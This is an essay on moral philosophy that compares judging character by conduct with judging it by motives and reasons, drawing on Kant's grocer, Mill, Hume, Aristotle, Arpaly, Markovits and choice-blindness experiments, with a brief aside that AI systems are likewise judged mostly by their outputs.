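# Judging moral character by conduct or by reasons, and inferring values from behaviour

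## What is being judged: the act, the motive or the person

Moral character is the set of lasting moral qualities that make someone honest or dishonest, kind or cruel. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato and Aristotle, and they still disagree about what we judge when we judge someone's character. Some think character is how a person stably tends to act and feel. Others look to the person's reasons for acting. The answer affects which excuses clear someone of blame and how much trust a good record justifies. The same questions now come up about AI systems, which people mostly judge by their outputs.

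The usual example is a shopkeeper described by the eighteenth-century German philosopher Kant in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (later writers tend to make him a grocer). He charges everybody the same fixed price, so a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. He has no particular affection for his customers, and treats them honestly only because it is profitable, since a merchant needs a good name where there is a lot of trade. In Kant's terms, he does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it.

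Kant's grocer, who charges a child a fair price out of self-interest, does the right thing, because the child ought to get a fair price. Most people feel that he deserves little credit for it. The story doesn't settle whether he is a good man, because Kant specifies his motive for only one kind of act. He might be devoted to his family, or might cheat his suppliers whenever he can hide it, and a judgement of his character would have to take that into account.

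The *moral worth* of an act is the credit or discredit that the agent deserves for it. In *Moral Worth*, the contemporary philosopher Arpaly distinguishes this from the act's desirability. If two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because an accountant advised it, the gifts are equally desirable, but the donors do not deserve equal praise. Blame varies in the same way. Someone who is rude to colleagues under the stress of grave news may deserve less blame than a genius who is rude to colleagues because they have lesser minds. Kant used the term more strictly, holding that only an act done from duty has moral worth and that a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy deserves encouragement but not esteem. Arpaly's wider sense is better for comparing theories because it leaves open which motives earn credit.

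Ordinary moral words do not clearly separate judgements of the act, the motive and the person. Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, points out that we may call it "just" when a storekeeper gives accurate change, even if he does so only to avoid losing customers. Here "just" describes what makes the act right. When we call an act "brave", "generous" or "kind", however, we are always saying something about why the person did it. People also apply "generous" both to single acts and to persons, and a good part of the dispute over character is about which of these uses comes first.

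### Mill on motive

Arpaly calls it a classroom cliché that the dispute divides Kantians, who look at motives, from utilitarians, who look only at results. The best evidence against the cliché comes from a utilitarian, the Victorian philosopher Mill. Utilitarians judge acts by the happiness they produce for everyone affected, but Mill held in *Utilitarianism* that motive, though irrelevant to the morality of an act, matters a great deal to the worth of the agent. On his view, a man who saves another from drowning does right, whatever his motive.

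J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected to this with the case of a tyrant who pulls an enemy out of the sea in order to torture him later. Davies thought this was surely not a right action. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. An intention is what the agent wills to do, and a motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant intends a rescue followed by torture, which is a different act from a rescue alone, and far worse. Mill held that a motive affects whether an act is right only if it changes what the agent does.

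The grocer fits this scheme. He intends to charge the child a fair price, as an honest grocer would, and the two men differ only in motive. So Mill can say that both do right and still think less of the first. Kant would reach the same verdict from a different theory of why fair pricing is right. A person's theory of right action therefore mostly doesn't determine their theory of character.

Mill and Kant seem to care about motive for different reasons. Mill thought a motive changes our estimate of an agent most when it points to a habitual disposition, a "bent of character" from which useful or hurtful acts are likely to come. His interest in motive was therefore at least partly about predicting conduct. Kant's was not, since he thought a good will would keep its whole value even if it never achieved its purpose.

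### Some terms

*Conduct* is what an agent does or fails to do, described without saying why. "The grocer charged the child the marked price" is a description of conduct. But as the case of the tyrant shows, sometimes nobody can say what a person is doing without mentioning what the person intends.

A *right-making feature* is a fact that makes an act right, for instance that the grocer's price takes no advantage of a child who cannot tell whether a price is fair. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that moved the agent, in the grocer's case that overcharging would lose him trade. The same fact can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason for it, and may also be what moves the Chancellor. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the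 same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A person can also be moved by something false, as when Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened.

A *disposition* is a tendency to act, feel or choose in a certain way under certain conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* uses the stock comparison with a sugar cube. A dry sugar cube is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and a person can likewise be generous while giving nothing at the moment. Dispositions of character allow exceptions, so a single lie need not show that a generally honest person is dishonest.

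An *occurrent motive* is a motive at work when the agent acts, whether or not the agent usually has it. If the prudent grocer feels sorry for a hungry child and gives her an apple, pity is his occurrent motive, even though he has no disposition to pity.

*Values* are what an agent cares about for its own sake and weighs when choosing. The grocer values his own advantage, and fair dealing is only a means to it. Values need a separate word because two agents can share a motivating reason but value different things. Suppose someone runs into a burning house because they can help a trapped child escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this consideration could move either a rescuer who cares about the child or one who expects praise and a reward. Both could truthfully answer, "Because I could get her out," but that would leave out what each of them values, which is what most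 people want to know.

### What character is, and what shows it

People often confuse the question of what character consists in with the question of what counts as evidence of it. Kant's grocer example makes this easy to do, because Kant could stipulate what the man was thinking. A customer in a real shop can see only the price, not the grocer's reasons for charging it.

Kant wrote that moral worth concerns the "inward principles" of actions, which we do not see. He thought that even the strictest self-examination cannot rule out some hidden self-love behind a person's own best deeds. Hume, whose ethics otherwise has little in common with Kant's, had made a similar point in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that when we praise an action, we are really praising the motive that produced it, and that we attend to the action as an outward sign because we cannot look at the motive directly.

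A doctor can take a fever as a sign of infection without thinking that the fever is the infection. Similarly, someone can hold that only reasons count in character while having only conduct to go by. Overlooking this distinction leads to two bad inferences. The first is that character is just conduct, because conduct is all that we can observe. Hume explained the appeal of this inference by saying that people get used to fixing their attention on signs and half forget the thing signified. The second is that conduct tells us nothing, because reasons are what count. Hume, in *Of the other virtues and vices*, a later part of the same book, ranked actions above words, and even above wishes and sentiments, as indications of character.

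An example from Arpaly illustrates the difference between conduct and the motive it suggests. Steve, a teacher, has not missed a class in twenty-six years, and we think well of him because his record suggests devotion to his students. But if we learned that he was blindly following a work ethic, and would have turned up just as faithfully to manage children working in an unsafe fireworks factory, we would think less of him, even though his attendance record would be the same.

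Judging character by dispositions raises the same problem as judging it by reasons, because a disposition may not show in anything the agent has done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Chester who badly wants to molest children but never does, because there is a police station across the street from the playground and he fears getting caught. He would abuse them if he thought he could get away with it. Hume gives the opposite case, a good person who is deprived of every chance to act by a dungeon or a desert, and comments that "Virtue in rags is still virtue". Neither man's record shows his disposition. So the view that character consists in dispositions is different from the view that people are the sum of their records, although the two are easy to confuse.

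### Two accounts of character

On the *dispositional account*, moral character is a set of stable dispositions to act, feel and choose in certain ways. A single act counts for or against a person through its link to these dispositions.

On the *reasons account*, an agent's moral standing depends on its reasons for acting and on how it responds to moral reasons. An agent earns credit for a right act when it acts for the reasons that make the act right.

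A dispositional account can consider motives because, as Hurka observes, a disposition can be a disposition to act from a particular motive. Its defenders can therefore think as badly of the prudent grocer as anyone else does, so "conduct versus motive" is a poor summary of how the two accounts differ. The accounts also lead to the same judgement of many people. Arpaly discusses Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who takes up good works after a long illness, sewing clothes for the poor and sending wood to women in childbirth, but loses interest in orphans as soon as her next lover comes along. She does badly on either account, because her charity does not last and seems to come from a love of the romance of being good. The accounts differ over people who act from an excellent motive once and never again, and over people whose dependable good conduct comes from a non-moral motive.

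The grocer's motive makes no difference to the child at the counter, who gets a fair price either way. It matters to people who must rely on him in conditions they have not seen. Suppose someone wants to hire him to run a kiosk at a railway station, where most customers pass through once and never come back. If he was protecting his good name all along, his twenty years of fair prices in a village shop are much weaker evidence of how he would charge at the kiosk than they seem, because a good name would benefit him much less there. Similarly, the corrupt Chancellor loses her reason for the tax once her husband sells the drinks company, even though child obesity has not changed.

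Someone deciding on a punishment has a different problem, because they are asking at least partly what the offender deserves for something already done. If character is a pattern of conduct, one cruel act after a blameless life is weaker evidence of bad character than the same act repeated every month, but if character is a matter of reasons, a single act done purely to cause pain may be substantial evidence. A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system is closer to the employer with the kiosk. It can test the system under some conditions but will use it under others, and it has to judge mostly from the outputs.

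## Judging by the pattern of conduct

The classic version of the dispositional account is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He held that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. This looks circular, because someone who does just acts already seems to be just. Aristotle answered by comparing justice to grammar. A person can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or at someone else's suggestion, but we call him a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar.

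On Aristotle's view, virtue requires more than a skill such as grammar does. We can judge a piece of craftsmanship by looking at it, whatever state its maker was in, but a person can do what a just man would do without acting justly. To act justly, he must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". Aristotle thought that the knowledge counted for little and the other two conditions for everything, and that people come to meet those two by doing just acts repeatedly.

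By this standard Kant's grocer is not just, however many fair prices he has charged, because he does not choose fair dealing for its own sake. Someone who chooses it for its own sake on only one afternoon is not just either. Aristotle also took the pleasure or pain that comes with an act as a sign of character. He counted a man who stands his ground in danger, but is pained by it, as a coward, even if his outward conduct is the same as a brave man's.

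Hume reached the same requirement of stability by thinking about blame. In *The same subject continu'd*, a section of the *Treatise* about free will, he observed that actions are "temporary and perishing". He argued that if an act comes from nothing lasting in a person, the act may be wrong, but it leaves nothing in him to hold against him. A man whose crimes came about by pure chance would be as innocent afterwards as on the day he was born. Hume was arguing against people who thought that free actions have no causes, and he said they would have to give up blaming anybody.

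Hume thought the point also explained how we already blame people. We do not blame them for harm they do by accident or in ignorance, because the causes of such acts are momentary. We blame them less for hasty wrongs than for planned ones, because a hasty temper shows itself only now and then and "infects not the whole character". And repentance wipes away a crime, especially if the person visibly reforms, because the crime made him a criminal only as proof of something bad in his mind, and it no longer proves that. This last claim is hard to accept in full, because the victim of a reformed burglar may agree that he is a different man now and still think he deserves some blame or punishment for the burglary. Hume's account seems to work better for judging what someone is like than for judging what he deserves.

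Scholars usually take Hume's "durable principles of the mind" to be lasting character traits. Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”*, argues that they are runs of connected thoughts and feelings around the time of an act, which may last only a few minutes, and that for Hume a single desire can be a virtue or a vice. Hume's opponents denied that actions have any causes in the mind, so he only needed to show that actions have some mental cause, however recent. When Hume lists everything in a wilful murder that might be the vice, he finds "only certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts" and doesn't mention a trait. On this reading, if we see a stranger look at a homeless man with concern and hand him £20, we can approve of her for her pity without believing anything about what she does on other days.

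If Chamberlain is right, Hume is at most a marginal example of the dispositional account. Hume's remark about hasty tempers is a problem for this reading, though, because he seems to reduce the blame on the ground that the rest of the person's character is sound. Chamberlain suggests that we expect a hasty wrongdoer to feel remorse, and that our approval of the remorse offsets some of our disapproval. That may well happen, but Hume does not explain the reduced blame this way.

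### Evidence of cowardice, or cowardice itself

In *The Gist of Excuses*, an essay on criminal law, the legal philosopher Gardner rejects Hume's view that acts are proofs of something in the mind. He writes that a person is dishonest if and only if she tends to act dishonestly, and that cowards are just people who tend to perform cowardly actions. On this account, cowardly acts add up to cowardice, rather than being symptoms of a hidden condition that further tests might fail to confirm. One such act does not make someone a coward, but even a first one counts against him whenever his cowardice is later in question.

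The two views differ on exceptions. Suppose a man runs away from a fire, and we then learn that he has stayed to help at fifty others. If acts are evidence of character, we may set aside the one we saw as misleading. On Gardner's view, it remains a small part of the total.

Another legal philosopher, Michael Moore, had objected that an account like this "doesn't say much about the person whose character it is". Gardner replies that the correct account of character, whichever it is, covers everything there is to say about a person's character, so Moore must be expecting a person to be something more substantial than a person is. That answers Moore, but it does not show that Gardner's account is correct. Hume's imagined good man in a dungeon is a harder case for the account, because he has no acts to add up. Gardner could say that the prisoner still tends to act well, since he would do so if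 he were let out. But then his goodness consists in the tendency, and any acts would be signs of it after all.

Gardner's standard for calling an act dishonest includes the reason for it and the spirit in which the person did it, so he is not saying that only conduct matters. He imagines pocketing someone else's cash without asking. If he did it to save the owner from an embarrassing revelation, as part of a practical joke, or because he thought the money was left out for him, he may have been meddlesome, puerile or presumptuous, but he was not dishonest. The joker and the thief might make the same movements, but only the thief's act counts towards making someone a dishonest person.

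### Judging by harm alone

A stricter view, stated bluntly in the blog essay *Rationalization Machines, But I Don't Care About Your Rational* (2026), ignores reasons altogether. Its examples are a wife who cheats on her husband because she has unmet needs and a boss who is rude to employees because of pressure from above. The blogger thinks both are bad people despite their reasons, because each could have taken a path that hurt nobody. On this view, a bad person is someone who consistently hurts people, and a murderer who is a good father is still a bad person.

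The philosopher Julia Driver holds a related but more careful view. Badhwar (2013), in *The International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, reports that Driver defines a virtue as a character trait that generally produces good consequences for others. But Driver uses consequences to decide which traits are virtues, and someone could accept that and still think the traits consist partly of motives.

The blogger's conduct-only view is less strict than it sounds, because it has exceptions. It does not cover choices in which every option hurts someone, or accidents such as closing a door on a hand the person could not have known was there. The blogger also thinks that people who are indifferent to the pain they cause, or never think of it, are considerably worse than people who notice it and push the thought away, even though the victims suffer the same. These qualifications depend on what the person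 knew and cared about, which a record of harm does not show. This leaves the narrower claim that we should ignore people's explanations when they knowingly and repeatedly hurt others.

The argument for this claim is that people are good at producing reasons for whatever they have already done. If the kind boss and the cruel boss can both explain themselves, we can't tell which is which from their explanations. The blog essay gives no evidence of how often people make up their reasons, but psychologists have been collecting such evidence for half a century.

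Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed studies in which people explained their own responses, and concluded that we may have little or no direct access to our higher-order mental processes. In one example, summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by judged articles of clothing laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost article far too often for its quality to be the explanation. When the researchers asked why they had chosen it, people gave other reasons and nobody mentioned its position. Virtually everybody denied that position might have had an effect when the researchers asked about it directly.

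That study compares groups, so it cannot show which individual shoppers were wrong about themselves. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, gave the participant the rejected face, and asked for the reasons for the choice. Participants also explained three choices made without a swap.

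Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers counted everyone who reported a suspicion in the interview afterwards. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Many participants explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the face they had rejected had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said it was for her dark hair. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, gave explanations of real and swapped choices about the same scores for emotion, detail and confidence.

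A preference between two strangers' faces is weak evidence about something as serious as adultery, but the same laboratory has also tried the trick on moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies, secretly reversed two of each person's answers, and asked about them. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains. So a fluent, confident explanation is weaker evidence of a person's reasons than most of us would like to think, even when we are explaining our own.

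### What the experiments leave standing

Reasons may still be the right measure of character even if people report them unreliably. A faulty bathroom scale gives bad readings, but weight still matters to health. The experiments depend on there being a fact about why people chose as they did. Nisbett and Wilson could call the shoppers' explanations mistaken only because they had good evidence that position had influenced the choices. Some of the explanations in the card experiment were also true. A few participants who were holding a solemn face said they had picked it because she smiled, which was true of the face they had originally chosen.

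We also seem able to judge people by motives they deny. Fileva, in *Two Senses of “Why”*, describes a woman who runs for office because she enjoys having power over others, but who sincerely believes she is doing her duty. If we found this out, we would judge her by her actual reasons rather than her account of them, and think of her as a power-monger with little insight into herself.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of the clothing study, which in its best-known form used stockings, are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to find. A shopper might know her reason for choosing a pair, that it seemed softer, without knowing that its position on the right caused it to seem that way.

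A sceptic could answer that perhaps nothing about the stockings moved the shopper, and she simply reached to the right and made up a reason afterwards. If much of what we do is like that, the reasons account has little to measure, because often there is no motivating reason to find. None of these experiments settles how common this is. But they mostly concern choices in which little is at stake and the options are close, which are the ones a trivial influence is most likely to tip. Someone who conducts an affair for a year has to arrange it, hide it, and repeatedly decide to continue it. It's hard to believe that no consideration moves her at any point, even if she would misdescribe it.

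So the argument from rationalisation supports a rule about evidence. Employees whose boss always has an explanation for shouting at them should give more weight to the tenth outburst than to the tenth explanation. Aristotle and Hume could both accept this, because it concerns how to find out what the boss is like. The blogger would need a further argument to conclude that the boss's reasons make no difference to what he is like, and the experiments don't provide one.

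### Stable conduct without the trait

The idea that a trait is only a pattern of behaviour has also met direct objections. Fileva criticises the twentieth-century philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who, on her reading, held that to call a man vain is roughly to say that he would do whatever he thought would win him the admiration and envy of others. But a man with an inferiority complex might also fit that description. He seeks admiration because he feels worthless, whereas a vain man seeks it because he thinks so well of himself. Similarly, a kind person and an obsequious one might both give their supervisor a birthday card.

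A defender of Ryle can reply that these pairs would eventually behave differently. The obsequious man will presumably stop sending cards once the supervisor retires, and the kind man may not. If a trait includes what someone would do in conditions that have never come up, then two people with the same record may still have different traits. This reply rescues the behavioural view from many of the examples, but it also removes most of the view's appeal, since nobody can observe what the man would do in conditions that never arise. And it doesn't help with Fileva's more extreme case, in which a neuroscientist secretly controls a man's brain so that he always seeks admiration. Even if the control extended to every condition, the man still would not be vain.

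Phobias are a more ordinary problem. A person with an incapacitating fear of heights may refuse every flight for decades, whatever the consequences. Fileva points out in *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?* that we do not call this person a coward. Nor do we explain a compulsive hand-washer's behaviour by saying that she is very clean. Such behaviour is about as stable as human conduct gets, so if stability were enough for a character trait, phobias and compulsions would be clear examples.

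Defining traits only by what people want, without reference to conduct, also fails. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that traits are enduring desires and aversions. This would separate the kind card-giver from the obsequious one, but it would also wrongly count phobias as traits, because a phobia is an enduring aversion. Fileva adds that the same desire can lie behind different traits. One person who wants to dominate others is openly aggressive, while another manipulates them, and we need to look at how they behave to tell which is which.

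### Traits as dispositions to respond to reasons

A more promising repair is to treat traits as dispositions to respond to reasons. Moreau (2005), in *Reasons and character*, defends a strong version. In her view these reasons are normative, which means they are facts that count for or against an act, whatever the agent wants. Fileva quotes her on a loyal person who exclaims, "I can't do that! That would be disloyal!" This person thinks that others could ask her to justify herself and that she could turn out to be wrong, so she is not just reporting an inhibition she is stuck with. The passenger who is terrified of heights, by contrast, does not usually regard his terror as a position he has to defend.

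Fileva accepts that traits are connected to reasons but thinks Moreau leaves something out. When we ask why someone did something, we may want to know her reason, or why she acted on that reason when she had others. Suppose Abe finds a stranger's wallet with $200 in it and returns it. He had a reason to return it and a reason, of a sort, to keep the money. When we say he returned it because he is honest, we explain why he acted on the first reason and not the second. If Abe had picked up his own lost wallet instead, nobody would use his character to explain it, since he had no sensible alternative.

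On Fileva's account, a trait usually involves a regularity in what someone does, and the values behind it incline the person to notice and act on some reasons more than others. Some traits also require a measure of success, since someone who never makes anyone laugh is not humorous. The account explains why the hand-washer is not just very clean. A person can reasonably value hygiene more than her neighbours do, but not so much that she repeatedly leaves the dinner table to wash her hands, so Fileva thinks something other than a value must be driving the hand-washer. The account also allows for a secret racist who has never said or done anything racist, because a person can have the values without acting on them.

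In her later paper, Fileva raises a difficulty for this approach. Some vices seem to rest only on gut reactions. She cites a Nazi officer in Quentin Tarantino's film *Inglourious Basterds* who compares hating Jews to hating rats. He says that people hate rats but not squirrels for no real reason, though the animals are much alike. Some real people also say they simply find homosexuality disgusting. If phobias are not vices because they do not respond to reasons, it is unclear why this sort of bigotry should be one.

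Fileva concludes that traits differ from phobias in whether there are moral reasons against having the reaction, not in how much control we have over it. A proud man may find it harder to grovel than someone with a phobia of spiders finds it to touch one, and therapists treat fear of flying partly by getting patients to reason about how safe planes are. To show the role of moral reasons, she imagines that rats evolve until they can feel humiliation as people do. We would then owe them respect, and a habit of shrinking from them would become a moral failing, even though the feeling of revulsion would be the same.

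This handles the bigot well, but phobias sometimes get in the way of duties. If a father's fear of heights keeps him from climbing up to his frightened child, he plainly has a moral reason to climb, yet most people would hesitate to call him a coward. Fileva can say that the reason no longer applies if he is unable to act on it, since she holds that such reasons apply to us only because we have capacities for reflection and control. But then whether his fear counts as part of his character depends partly on his degree of control after all. Her proposal also stretches the idea that traits are dispositions to respond to reasons. The bigot's disgust counts as part of his character because he fails to respond to the reasons against it, even though the disgust is not itself a response to any reason.

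Although it leaves these points unresolved, the repair settles much of the dispute between the dispositional account and the reasons account. Defenders of both accounts can now say that the kind and the obsequious card-givers have different characters, and that the terrified passenger is not a coward.

They still disagree about time, because a disposition, unlike a reason, has to last. Fileva says that a habitually rude person who one day manages to be kind acts out of character but deserves praise, possibly more than someone who is kind by habit. Aristotle would deny that the rude person had acted as a kind person does, since the act did not come from a firm character. The repair also leaves open which reasons a good person has to respond to. Steve, a teacher in one of Arpaly's examples, responds very dependably to reasons, but only to those that his work ethic gives him.

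## Judging by the reasons the agent acted on

On the reasons account, we think less of Steve because his reasons have little to do with why a teacher should turn up for his students. Arpaly's formula is that an agent deserves praise for doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. To apply it, we list the features that make the act right and the considerations that moved the agent, then check whether anything appears on both lists.

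The argument for the formula starts from the feeling that Kant's grocer does right only by accident. This can't just mean that the profit motive is unreliable, because his fair prices still seem accidental in a world Arpaly imagines, where an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit always leads to right actions. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal. He ends up with a superb novel, but what attracted him has nothing to do with what makes it superb. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, rejects Arpaly's formula but agrees that even extreme reliability would earn the grocer no credit.

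### Good will and ill will

Arpaly calls responsiveness to moral reasons *good will*, and sorts wrong acts by what they show about the agent's good will. Suppose Jeanne is very rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If she comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time, and has never met anyone who minded, she hurt him by accident.

Or Jeanne might have had a long day and want to let off steam by saying whatever comes into her head, even though it is obviously offensive to Joseph. She has nothing against him, but his feelings should have stopped her and did not. She deserves blame because she has too little good will. Finally, Jeanne might enjoy making people suffer, and be rude in order to hurt him. This is *ill will*, acting for a reason that by its nature conflicts with morality. The wish to let off steam conflicts with morality only in some circumstances. Other things being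 equal, Arpaly blames an agent more for a wrong done from ill will than for the same wrong done from a lack of good will.

Joseph hears the same words in every version. He might learn more from what Jeanne does when she sees his reaction, since she would presumably be mortified if she had meant no harm and pleased if she had meant to be cruel.

This ranking compares motives for the same wrong, so it does not imply that every sadist is a worse person than every opportunist. Arpaly thinks someone indifferent enough to kill for profit is much worse than someone who enjoys unnerving his subordinates.

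People can lack good will because they do not see what matters, or because they see it and do not care enough. Arpaly describes a parent who runs her adult son's life and cannot grasp what "paternalism" means, however often people explain it. Mary, by contrast, knows she promised to return a friend's book and feels guilty about keeping it, but it is freezing outside and she wants to get on with her novel. It is often hard to tell which problem someone has, such as whether a spouse doesn't see the dust or doesn't mind it. People tend to notice what they care about, so the two problems often occur together.

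### Matching reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a more exact version of the idea, the Coincident Reasons Thesis. On this thesis, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act.

Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth: Having It Both Ways*, gives the example of Arthur, who has promised to help his friend Bert move house. On the day, Arthur would rather watch a football match, so he rings Bert to say he is ill. Before he can say it, Bert mentions that his new housemate is Betty, who has a lot of influence in Arthur's industry. Arthur rushes over to impress her.

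Let's assume that helping is right because Arthur promised and because Bert needs the help. Arthur acts on neither reason for its own sake, so there is no match and he earns no credit. If he had gone because he had promised and because Bert could not manage alone, the match would be complete. It would be partial if he had gone partly for Bert and partly for Betty, or if he hated breaking promises but did not care whether Bert struggled. Markovits holds that moral worth comes in degrees, so Arthur would earn some credit in these cases.

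When motives are mixed, Arthur may deserve some credit even if he would not have gone without Betty there. Arpaly gives the example of a student who has always wanted to take calculus but doubts her ability, and signs up only when it will meet a degree requirement. It would be unjust to treat her like a classmate who had no interest in calculus at all. Arthur may similarly have wanted to help Bert but needed a push.

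Even the scheming Arthur acts on Bert's need in one sense, because if Bert needed nothing, Arthur could not show what a good friend he is. Markovits therefore counts only non-instrumental reasons, which an agent acts on for their own sake. The agent does not need to know the correct moral theory, since any plausible theory gives us a non-instrumental reason to save a child from a burning house. Markovits also holds that the agent needs no beliefs about right and wrong.

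Markovits also thinks that her thesis has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts this against utilitarianism. If she is right, theories of right action and theories of moral worth are less independent than Mill and Kant's agreement about the grocer suggested.

### Caring about what is right

Other philosophers doubt that someone can earn moral credit without caring whether the act was right. Barbara Herman points out that the wish to help can lead a person to help an art thief struggling with a heavy painting. Someone with this motive does right only when helping happens to be right. Herman therefore thinks that an act has moral worth only if the agent was interested in its rightness. Philosophers call this interest the *motive of duty*.

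Paulina Sliwa argues for a similar view with the case of Jean, who gives a friend a lift to work to spare her the embarrassment of being late. If Jean cares only about sparing her friend embarrassment, the same desire might lead her to murder the friend's embarrassing ex-boyfriend. Toppinen (2018), in *From duty for the right reasons*, suggests a reply on behalf of Arpaly and Markovits. Perhaps the lift is right because it helps the friend without significantly harming anyone else. Someone who responded to that would be unlikely to kill the ex-boyfriend.

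After the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, some Jewish extremists said that the murder was horrible mostly because a Jew had killed a Jew. Arpaly's main case against the motive of duty imagines one of these extremists, Ron, who badly wants to kill a woman called Tamara. He believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not people in general. Tamara is Jewish, and Ron wants to do the right thing, so he leaves her alone. His concern for duty is sincere, and he is correct that he ought not to kill her. But he deserves no praise, because her ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

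Defenders of the motive of duty have replies. Sliwa requires the agent to know that the act is right, as well as to want to do right. Ron's belief is true, but he infers it from a false and racist principle, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge, just as someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time. Zoë Johnson King, who does not require knowledge, holds that an act has moral worth if the agent deliberately does the right thing. She suggests that this means wanting to do it and succeeding through effort and skill. She can say that Ron succeeds by luck, because he has no skill at telling which killings are wrong.

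These replies seem to work, but they rely on knowledge or skill rather than the desire to do right, since Ron has that desire. Singh observes that defenders of right-making features could add the same conditions to their own view. Ron's case therefore refutes only the claim that a sincere desire to do right is enough, which neither Sliwa nor Johnson King makes.

It is still unclear whether an agent needs this desire at all. The way we ordinarily praise people suggests not. Isserow notes that if someone helps an elderly man carry his groceries to his car because she feels for him, we praise her without first finding out whether she was thinking about duty. Arpaly would add the case of Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while believing that it is wrong. Michael Smith goes further, arguing that someone who cares only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, has a fetish. In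 his view, good people care directly about their children and friends, and about honesty and justice.

But in some cases the desire to do right is just what we would hope for. Toppinen discusses an example of Sliwa's, in which Anna's alcoholic sister has lost her job and asks for money. Anna can't tell whether the money would save her sister from homelessness or delay her seeking treatment. She asks a friend with good judgement, who tells her to refuse, and she does. The friend is right, but Anna doesn't know why, so she can't be acting on the feature that makes it right to refuse. Toppinen suggests that she might act on a looser thought, such as that refusing is best for her sister or for everyone. That's possible, but it is simpler to say that Anna wants to do the right thing and that this is to her credit.

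Isserow concludes that either motive can give an act moral worth. This view fits the cases better than the stricter views do. It also explains why we don't much care whether the woman with the groceries was thinking of the old man or of her duty, as long as she wasn't thinking of a reward.

### Whether matching reasons are enough

Joshua Gert objects to the Coincident Reasons Thesis because it requires motives to match moral reasons in strength as well as content. A motivating reason has one kind of strength, which is how powerfully it moves the agent, but a moral reason has two. Its *justifying strength* is its power to make an act permissible, and its *requiring strength* is its power to make an act obligatory. If a stranger is trapped in a fire, that justifies a passer-by in running in at great risk to himself, but most people don't think it requires him to. So there is no single answer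 to how strongly this reason would have to move him to match its moral strength.

If we amended the thesis so that motives had to match only requiring strength, a passer-by moved strongly enough by the stranger's danger to run in would be a worse match than someone who did the minimum that duty demands. Gert argues that we would then have to say either that heroic acts have less moral worth than minimal ones or that no act goes beyond duty.

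This is a good objection to requiring that strengths match, but a defender could drop that requirement and still require the content to match. Arpaly already does this. She requires the right-making features to move the agent and gives more praise the stronger the agent's moral concern, so the hero earns high praise. However, her formula does not obviously count against someone who cares a great deal about one right-making feature and ignores the others.

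Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue*, illustrates this problem with two women who each give Annabelle an unwanted cookie because it will make her happy. Olivia is an ordinary kind person. Trudy is obsessed with Annabelle and would do anything to make her happy, including hurting other people. Harman thinks that Olivia deserves praise and Trudy deserves none. But both women act for Annabelle's happiness, which is central to what makes the gift right. If responding to one central feature is enough, Trudy deserves praise too. If an agent has to respond to every feature, including that the gift burdens nobody and breaks no promise, then even Olivia doesn't deserve praise, because nobody keeps track of that much.

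The most attractive reply Harman can find for Arpaly is that the gift is right because it makes Annabelle happy and there is no reason against it. Olivia plausibly responds to both facts without spelling out the second, while Trudy does not care whether there is a reason against the gift. But Harman doubts that Arpaly can use this reply and still praise Huckleberry Finn, who is unlikely to be responding to the whole balance of reasons for and against what he does.

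Another option is to give Trudy a little credit for the cookie and say that our low opinion of her is about what she would do to other people for Annabelle's sake. This seems reasonable, since she hurts nobody this time. But then judging a person requires considering more than their reasons for the act being judged.

Singh's example of the hard truth is more difficult because the consideration the agent neglects is present. A woman can tell her friend something painful or lie to spare her feelings. She cares deeply about the truth and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without stopping to think, and this happens to be the right choice. Singh thinks she does right by accident, because she never weighed her friend's pain against the value of honesty. Arpaly could say that the act shows good will in one respect and a lack of it in another. The friend would probably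 feel this too, grateful for the honesty but hurt by how easily it came. But that reply doesn't settle how much credit the woman deserves for making the right choice.

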